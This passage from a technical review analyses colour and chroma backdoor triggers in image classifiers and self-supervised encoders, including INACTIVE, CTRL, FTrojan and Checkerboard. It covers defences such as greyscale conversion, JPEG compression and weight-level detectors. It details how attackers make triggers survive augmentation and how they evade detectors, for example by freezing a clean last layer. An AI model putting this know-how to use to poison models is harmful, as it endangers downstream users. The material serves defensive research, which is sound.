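Zhang and colleagues argue that real encoders also learn to ignore changes that merely resemble augmentations. They trained a classifier on an encoder's features to distinguish WaNet's warped images from SimCLR's augmented copies, and it performed poorly. This supports their argument for warping, but it is not direct evidence about colour because WaNet moves pixels without changing their colours.

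### INACTIVE: moving away from the augmentations

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, INACTIVE, to avoid changes that resemble augmentations. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, knows which augmentations its developer used, and retrains the encoder before passing it to the victim, who trains only the final classifier.

A second network generates a different trigger for each picture. The attacker trains this network and the encoder in alternation, and one part of the objective pushes triggered pictures away from augmented ones:

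Loss = −mean( ‖H(x′) − H(x̃)‖ + ‖S(x′) − S(x̃)‖ + ‖V(x′) − V(x̃)‖ + ‖L(x′) − L(x̃)‖ )

Here *x′* is the triggered picture and *x̃* is an augmented copy of the original. *H*, *S* and *V* are hue, saturation and value from HSV. *L* is lightness from HSL, a related colour space, and equals the average of the largest and smallest RGB numbers. Each term measures the distance between the two pictures in one coordinate. The minus sign makes training increase these distances.

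On its own, this loss would favour garish pictures, so a second part of the objective keeps the triggered picture close to the original, as measured by PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and another distance between features. A third part makes the encoder give triggered pictures the same features as a reference picture of the target class.

INACTIVE can alter value and lightness, which both measure brightness, as well as chroma, so part of its trigger can survive conversion to grey.

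Zhang and colleagues tested how much each part of the attack contributes, using encoders trained on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Removing the colour-distance loss reduced the attack's success on three classification tasks from 98–99.8% to 52–68%, so it still worked more than half the time. Training the trigger network without the term that aligns triggered pictures with the reference picture reduced success to 7–23%.

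### Comparing attackers with different powers

INACTIVE succeeded on an average of 99.09% of images across six pairings of a training dataset with a different classification task. The paper compares INACTIVE's 99.99% under BYOL on CIFAR-10 with 61.90% for CTRL. This comparison is unequal because INACTIVE's attacker controls the encoder's training, while CTRL's attacker only poisons data, a difference Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a table caption. The CTRL figures come from Li's original paper.

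Another of their tests is closer to a fair comparison. They planted several earlier triggers using BadEncoder, a method that retrains a clean encoder to give triggered pictures the features of a reference picture. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, also notes that BadEncoder requires control of training. The patch in the table used a related method, DRUPE.

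| Trigger | Average success | Range over six pairings |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet's warp | 10.9% | 5.2–18.0% |
| Xpro2 photo filter | 21.5% | 5.9–42.4% |
| Kelvin photo filter | 25.9% | 1.2–73.0% |
| CTRL's waves | 29.3% | 3.3–98.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.9% | 96.1–98.4% |
| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 98.0–99.8% |

CTRL has a low average success rate, but its waves succeeded 97.95% of the time when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and the task was to recognise road signs. When the encoder was trained on STL-10, they succeeded only 8.17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the table shows that CTRL is ineffective across tasks, which is too strong given the 97.95% result.

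INACTIVE still has an advantage in this test because the attacker optimises its trigger together with the encoder, while the other triggers were fixed in advance. The visible patch was one of those fixed triggers and did nearly as well, so an attacker who controls training can plant a reliable backdoor without optimising the trigger's colour. The colour loss matters mainly when the trigger also has to be faint.

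The two photo filters change colour across the whole picture, much as jitter does, and their low averages fit the theory. But WaNet did worse than either filter, so resemblance to colour augmentation can't be the only reason these triggers failed.

An attacker who only poisons data can also do much better than CTRL. Sun and colleagues trained a trigger generator against a simulated victim that cropped, recoloured and blurred its images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded on 85–95% of images across the three training methods. On ImageNet-100, it succeeded on 99.1% after the victim added blur. Its trigger could change each RGB value by up to 8 levels and was not limited to chroma.

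That attack depended heavily on SimCLR's temperature, a setting that affects how strongly training separates different pictures. Its success rate was 81.9% at a temperature of 0.8 but only 10.2%, about chance, at 0.1. A victim could choose the lower temperature with little change in clean accuracy.

### How faint the triggers are

INACTIVE averages 41.07 dB PSNR and 0.9763 SSIM, while CTRL scored 32.4 dB PSNR in the same tests. CTRL's score is consistent with its test-time strength of 100, not the weaker waves in its training images. The comparison is fair for images submitted to a deployed model, but it makes CTRL's training images seem more heavily altered than they are.

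The 41.07 dB average also conflicts with the paper's ablation study, which reports a PSNR of 25.65 dB for the encoder trained on STL-10 and tested on house numbers. If the paper's other scores are right, that pairing would need a PSNR of about 53 dB for the average to be 41.07 dB. With 25.65 dB, the average would be about 36.4 dB.

All these scores come from encoders trained with SimCLR. With four other training methods, INACTIVE succeeded on 99.6% of images, but its trigger was less faint on average. Average PSNR fell to 28.4 dB, a typical error of about 10 levels, compared with a little over 2 levels at 41 dB.

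Zhang and colleagues also asked five trained participants to judge 50 clean and 50 triggered ImageNet pictures for each attack. Participants were wrong 49.5% of the time with INACTIVE, about the rate for guessing. With CTRL they were wrong 29.2% of the time, so they could often spot its chroma waves, although Li and colleagues claim the pattern is invisible. Five people are too few to show how well others would do, and the strength of CTRL's waves in this test is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also note that INACTIVE sometimes leaves slight colour changes that people can detect.

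### What colour augmentation protects against

Colour augmentation should work best against broad tints, but it offers less protection in supervised training. Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation during supervised training, and their uniform colour shift still succeeded. Supervised training rewards a network for using any remaining clue to the label, whereas self-supervised training rewards it for giving the altered copies of an image the same features. The photo-filter results are the closest test of broad tints on self-supervised encoders, since nobody in these studies tried a uniform shift on them.

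Jitter gives little protection against fine chroma patterns, and greyscale conversion removes them only from the converted copies. Converting half of the copies instead of a fifth would reduce the share of pairs with colour in both copies from 64% to 25%. This might weaken CTRL, but it would probably also reduce accuracy on tasks where colour is useful. It would have less effect on a trigger that also changes brightness.

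Augmentation in the original training is weak protection when the attacker retrains the encoder afterwards. The victim can't easily repair the damage by disturbing colour later, either. Zhang and colleagues added two kinds of random noise to hue, saturation and value while training the final classifier and again when using it. The INACTIVE attack still succeeded on 91–100% of images.

These attackers are easy to confuse. *FIDA* (2026), an attack on self-supervised face encoders, lists what appears to be INACTIVE under data poisoning, although INACTIVE's attacker controls training. *DSBA* (2026), another attack whose trigger adapts to each picture, describes CTRL's trigger as resistant to augmentation, but Sun and colleagues' result with blur shows that it resists only some augmentations.

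Self-supervised training can also make poisoned images harder to find. Anti-backdoor learning looks for images that a network learns unusually fast. In Li's 2023 paper, when it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in self-supervised training. The self-supervised encoder learns the waves and the object together, so it doesn't learn the poisoned images noticeably faster than the others. *DEFUSE* (2026) also reports that most detectors designed for supervised training are ineffective for self-supervised encoders, and proposes reconstructing images from the backdoored features instead.

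Li and colleagues found that the poisoned images can also be detected because they form an unusually tight cluster in the encoder's features. A method that searched for dense clusters caught 99.6% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images without flagging any clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours. A faster version took ten seconds, caught 96.6%, and wrongly flagged 10.2% of clean images. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to 13.3%, close to chance.

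## Defences that act on colour

A defender who suspects a colour trigger can remove the colour from every image, discard only the fine colour detail, or search the data and the trained network for traces of the trigger.

### Greyscale conversion

Greyscale conversion keeps only a pixel's luminance, Y, so it removes a trigger confined to chroma, except for traces left by rounding and clipping. The tint from the first section, (0, −2, +9), lowers Y by about 0.15. If software stores the grey image in whole numbers, about 15% of the pixels become one level darker and the rest do not change. The trace is stronger where blue is close to 255, because clipping cuts off most of the increase in blue.

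A brightness shift survives completely, and a trigger in one RGB channel survives in part. Lowering blue from 128 to 110, as in the face-video attack, lowers Y by about 2 levels. A hue shift can also survive, since rotating the light brown pixel's hue by 10 degrees raises its Y by 7.8 levels.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) measured how much this reduces accuracy. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images for networks trained on unpoisoned images.

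| Change to the training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 77.4% | 62.0% |
| Greyscale | 92.4% | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| JPEG | 85.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

A defence against backdoors would have to convert the test images as well. This barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it was 92.6%. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, probably because colour helps to separate similar classes.

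Liu and colleagues studied poisoned training images that make a network fail on normal photographs, rather than backdoors. A poison made of broad patches of colour cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 21.1%, and greyscale training restored it to 93.0%. A poison made of fine patterns cut accuracy to 8.2%, and greyscale training raised it only to 9.1%. When the team redesigned the colour-patch poison to withstand greyscale conversion, accuracy was still only 16.6% after conversion.

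*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a related failure of a colour-removing defence. Its attack recolours each image to fool an ordinary network. Training networks on grey CIFAR-10 images made them less accurate and more vulnerable to almost every attack. An attacker who designs a new change for each image can alter brightness instead of colour. A chroma trigger is less flexible because the attacker has to choose it before the victim trains the network.

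Greyscale training also leaves the wrong labels in place. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, more than 2,000 pictures keep the attacker's label but no longer have a visible trigger. They would then have the same effect as ordinary labelling mistakes, which might lower the network's accuracy a little further.

### Recolouring and the move to brightness

A defender who receives a finished RGB network may not be able to retrain it on grey images. The recolouring defence by Jiang and colleagues avoids this retraining by using DDColor to recolour a grey version of each image, so the network still receives colour images. DDColor extracts features that describe the content of the grey image, uses them to predict suitable colours, and merges the two. The new colours therefore come from what DDColor has learned about objects, not from the tint in the incoming image.

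As described earlier, recolouring cut the uniform shift's success rate to about 7% and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly four points. Greyscale training lowered accuracy by about two points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although they used different networks and training. Milder colour changes seem to be much less effective. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that altering hue, contrast, brightness or saturation had only a limited effect on backdoors.

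An attacker who expects greyscale conversion can put the trigger in brightness. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises and lowers alternate pixels by 10 levels. The change is the same in red, green and blue, so greyscale conversion would leave the pattern intact. The attack succeeded on 95.7% of test images after the pattern was added to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with every label kept correct.

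The pattern is much stronger than FTrojan's, with a PSNR of 28.1 dB before clipping, compared with 40.9 dB for FTrojan on CIFAR-10. People also see fine patterns better in brightness than in colour. Greyscale conversion therefore doesn't stop a determined attacker, but it removes the advantage of hiding the trigger in chroma.

Yang and colleagues also calculated two patterns from the statistics of CIFAR-10 images, limiting both to changes of 10 levels. The pattern that could differ between red, green and blue succeeded on 10.2% of images, while the one restricted to brightness succeeded on 93.5%. This counts against the earlier prediction that fine chroma patterns are among the easiest for a network to learn. However, the test doesn't separate the effects of chroma and brightness, because the first pattern could use both and may also have been arranged differently.

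### What JPEG does to chroma

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) lists two steps of JPEG compression that reduce chroma detail. After converting the image to YCbCr, the encoder shrinks the two chroma channels, usually to half their width and height. It then applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 values, divides each coefficient by a step size, and rounds the result, so small coefficients become zero.

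Shrinking a chroma channel usually means averaging each square of four pixels. Suppose a plain area has a Cb of 110, and one trigger alternately adds and subtracts 4 while another adds 4 everywhere.

| Trigger | Four Cb values before | Stored average | Four Cb values after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 110, 110, 110, 110 |
| Alternating | 114, 106, 106, 114 | 110 | 110, 110, 110, 110 |
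| Uniform | 114, 114, 114, 114 | 114 | 114, 114, 114, 114 |

The alternating pattern has gone, and no later step can recover it. The uniform shift is untouched.

FTrojan's waves lie between these extremes. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave with index (k, k) by cos²(πk/64). The finest wave, (31, 31), keeps 0.2% of its amplitude, while the middle one, (15, 15), keeps 55%, so its peaks fall from 1.9 levels to about 1.0.

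Rounding should remove the rest. The sample tables in the JPEG standard use larger steps for chroma than for luminance at most frequencies, such as 99 compared with 29 at index (3, 3). Common software roughly halves the steps at a quality setting of 75 and divides them by five at 90, so the step for fine chroma detail is about 50 or 20. The weakened middle wave adds at most about 4 to any coefficient, which is less than half a step at either setting, so it rounds to zero unless the picture's own detail brings the coefficient close to a rounding boundary.

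HCBA's wavelet pattern should also disappear, but because of rounding rather than averaging. Much of the pattern can survive the averaging because it changes over about two pixels at a time. But the changes are only about one level on average, which adds up to no more than about 8 in a typical block, too little to survive rounding at a quality of 90.

### JPEG in practice

The closest measurement on a chroma trigger comes from Li and colleagues' study of lossy compression. Re-saving the FTrojan images from their modified encoder as JPEG files cut the attack's success to 25.6% at a quality of 90 and to 10.8% at a quality of 50.

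The 25.6% rate at 90 is higher than the calculation suggests. The modified encoder's uneven compression sometimes activated the backdoor without FTrojan's waves, which may explain the difference. This makes the rate weak evidence that the waves survived.

The cost in accuracy depends on the quality setting and on whether the network trains on compressed images. Liu and colleagues used a quality of 10, which is very harsh. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 85.4% when they compressed only the training images and to 79.6% when they compressed the test images too. (One of their tables gives 88.7% instead of 85.4%, which looks like a copying error from another defence.)

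Gentler compression can reduce accuracy much less. Li and colleagues' clean networks classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after JPEG 2000 compression and 93.2–93.8% with three other methods. They had first enlarged the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which probably protected some detail. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy fall eight points at a JPEG quality of 75 when they compressed only the test images. A defender should therefore compress the training images in the same way.

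An attacker who expects JPEG compression could use a stronger or coarser chroma pattern. At CTRL's test-time strength of 100, the middle wave would contribute up to about 14 to a coefficient, enough to survive at a quality of 90 but not at 75. A coarser pattern would survive more easily but would also be easier to see. JPEG keeps roughly the chroma detail that people can see, so a fine pattern that survives has lost much of its invisibility. The uniform shift is an exception because JPEG barely affects it.

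Other attackers design the trigger around compression. Li and colleagues divided pictures into a checkerboard of regions and had the encoder store more detail in alternate regions, so that the pattern of sharper and blurrier areas became the trigger. With a 2 × 2 checkerboard, the attack succeeded on 95.7% of road signs after the team re-saved the images at a JPEG quality of 75. The attacker must control the encoder but not the victim's training.

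*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports success rates of 81.8%, 99.5% and 99.7% for three triggers on CIFAR-10 after JPEG compression. Li and colleagues note that attacks of this type usually require the attacker to take part in training.

### Smoothing only the chroma channels

A defender could smooth Cb and Cr and leave luminance sharp. Converting CIFAR-10 to greyscale lowers accuracy by two points. A chroma-smoothed picture contains everything in the greyscale version plus the broad colours, so a network trained on such pictures should lose little more than that, and probably less.

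Smoothing the whole picture can reduce accuracy far more, as the FTrojan tests showed. Liu and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks scored 94.2% with a Gaussian filter, 85.9% with a median filter, and only 45.3% with a filter that replaces each pixel with its neighbourhood's average. The last figure is probably so low because the network was trained on heavily blurred pictures and then had to classify sharp ones.

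Replacing each 4 × 4 square of chroma values with its average would leave an estimated 0.5% of FTrojan's middle wave and 0.2% of its finest one. It would also cancel a Haar pattern in HH2, because the pattern raises half the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch and lowers the other half by the same amount. HCBA's longer, overlapping filters would make the cancellation less exact.

These calculations don't show how a trained network would behave. The filter tests in FTrojan and HCBA can't isolate the effect of blurring colour because they blurred brightness as well. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG with reduced chroma resolution is a close practical substitute for blurring colour alone, since it removes fine colour detail and changes luminance only slightly.

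An attacker could respond with a fine brightness pattern or a broad tint. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can also adapt to blur. On CIFAR-10, moderate or strong Gaussian blur with a 3 × 3 filter cut the success rate of their checkerboard trigger from 95.7% to nearly zero. When they doubled the size of the squares and poisoned 100 images instead of 20, the attack succeeded on 51–71% of blurred images. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised this to 98–99.8%. The same changes would make a chroma pattern easier to see.

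### Searching for unusual frequencies

Zeng and colleagues argued in 2021 that many triggers leave unusual high-frequency traces, and they designed a smooth trigger without these traces. A detector based on this idea should examine the chroma channels, Cb and Cr, separately, because a pure chroma trigger does not appear in a greyscale copy of the image. Fine patterns should also stand out in Cb and Cr, since photographs have little fine detail in those channels.

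The test could be very sensitive to a known trigger. On large images, FTrojan adds 50 to the same two chroma coefficients in every block. An ImageNet picture has 49 blocks, so averaging a coefficient over them reduces random variation sevenfold and leaves the trigger's contribution unchanged. An attacker could counter this by changing the frequency or reversing the wave from block to block, but that would also make the trigger harder for a network to learn.

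Detectors do much worse on patterns they haven't seen. Li and colleagues trained simple detectors on the strength of each frequency in an image. A detector trained on their 8 × 8 checkerboard of sharper and blurrier regions had a balanced accuracy of 71.0% on new images with that pattern, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 2 × 2 version and 52.5% on FTrojan images from their modified encoder. Even a detector trained on those FTrojan images detected them poorly.

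FREAK, a 2023 detector, disturbs the frequencies of an incoming image and measures how the network's top score changes. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it caught only 49.1% of triggered images, even though the checkerboard trigger is almost entirely high-frequency, and wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, it caught 30.1% and wrongly flagged 6.8%.

Yang and colleagues used knowledge of the exact checkerboard pattern to estimate how much of it each image contained, then subtracted that amount. This cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 50.0% without reducing clean accuracy, but the rate rose again to 89.2% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength at test time.

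### Reconstructing a colour trigger

Neural Cleanse and similar methods try to recover the trigger from a trained network. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many of these methods work on fixed patches but work less well on triggers that adapt to each image. UNICORN searches for a wider range of triggers, which should include colour shifts.

A uniform colour shift should be one of the easier triggers to reconstruct, because it consists of only three numbers. For each class, a defender could search for the smallest shift that pushes most clean images into that class, then check whether one class needs a much smaller shift than the others. Jiang and colleagues' attacker had to train a surrogate network for every candidate shift, but a defender only has to run the trained network on a few hundred images. False alarms are likely where colour naturally helps identify a class. An attacker could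 make the search harder by varying the shift with each image's content.

Fine patterns that cover the whole image are harder to recover. Yang and colleagues tried BTI-DBF, a recent method that separates an image's normal content from possible trigger features. Images with the reconstructed triggers were classified into all classes about equally, so the triggers didn't reveal the attacker's target class. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method can't isolate a pattern that overlaps with the image everywhere. FTrojan's waves also cover the whole image and could cause the same problem.

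### Inspecting the finished network

Some recent detectors ignore images altogether. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look for a backdoor in the weights of a network's last layer. (SemPurify's first author is a different Yu.) For features *f*, that layer gives class *i* the score

z_i = w_i · f + b_i

where w_i is a list of weights and b_i is a fixed bonus for the class. If a trigger adds δ to the features, the network chooses the target class *t* over another class *j* only when

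(w_t − w_j) · (f + δ) + (b_t − b_j) > 0

Training can satisfy this by turning w_t towards δ, lengthening w_t or raising b_t, each of which can make the target class look different from the others. This holds whether the trigger was in colour or brightness, as long as it changes the features.

DFBScanner combines up to 62 measurements of a network's weights and biases, such as their average, spread and length. It flags a network whose measurements differ too much from those of clean networks. In a test with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, it caught 97.2% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. Neural Cleanse caught 45.3% and wrongly flagged 13.8%.

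The benchmark included neither FTrojan nor uniform colour shifts. The closest trigger it included was BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. In an EfficientNet with this backdoor, the target class had unusually large weights and the largest bonus. In a PreactResNet18, the target class's average weight looked normal, and only the lower tail of its weight distribution was unusual. A detector that relied on average weights could therefore miss the backdoor in the PreactResNet18.

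These results may also be optimistic because Yu and colleagues chose the measurements and thresholds using 864 backdoored and 160 clean networks, which few defenders would have, and because they poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than some clean-label attacks need. Detection was weaker on CIFAR-10, ranging from 66% for a small convolutional network to 100% for ResNet18 and GoogLeNet.

An attacker who controls training can evade DFBScanner by taking the last layer from a clean network and keeping it fixed while planting the backdoor. This cut detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, but it lowered the attack's success by 8–9 points and clean accuracy by 2–3 points. Most of the chroma attacks assume an attacker who only supplies poisoned images and so can't do this.

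Other model-level detectors have done less well. MM-BD looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually large margin. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, it caught 38.7% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean ones. It also missed Yang and colleagues' checkerboard on CIFAR-10, where the target class's margin of 5.0 was within the other classes' range of 4.7 to 6.0.

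The poisoning rate also matters for methods that inspect training data. *SCR* tested Beatrix and other methods on FTrojan at a 5% poisoning rate, and detection usually succeeded. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Beatrix gave the checkerboard's target class a score of 1.3, far below its alarm level of 7.4. Only 20 of that class's 5,000 images carried the trigger, so there was little to detect. An attacker with a chroma trigger could also try poisoning fewer images, since FTrojan still worked on CIFAR-10 with only 50 poisoned images.

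### Networks trained on other colour spaces

Converting all images to YCbCr before training should offer little protection, by the first-layer argument in the first section. The attacker wouldn't need to change the trigger, and the network might even learn it more easily because it receives the chroma channels directly.

The effect of converting images to HSV is harder to predict, mainly because hue is unstable in nearly grey areas. A one-level difference between red, green and blue gives a grey pixel a definite hue, so ordinary camera noise makes hue vary widely there. FTrojan's faint waves would also cause large changes in hue in these areas, but the natural variation could hide them. The published tests of FTrojan, HCBA and Color Backdoor don't include networks retrained on converted images, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

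Comparing two networks, one trained on RGB images and the other on greyscale copies, looks more promising. A defender could flag any image on which they disagree, because a chroma trigger would push the RGB network towards the attacker's class but leave the greyscale network's prediction almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' RGB network misclassified 5.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and their grey network 7.4%. Two such networks would therefore disagree on between 2.1% and 12.7% of clean images, and each disagreement would be a false alarm. An attacker could defeat the comparison by adding a brightness pattern to the chroma trigger, so that both networks learn the backdoor.
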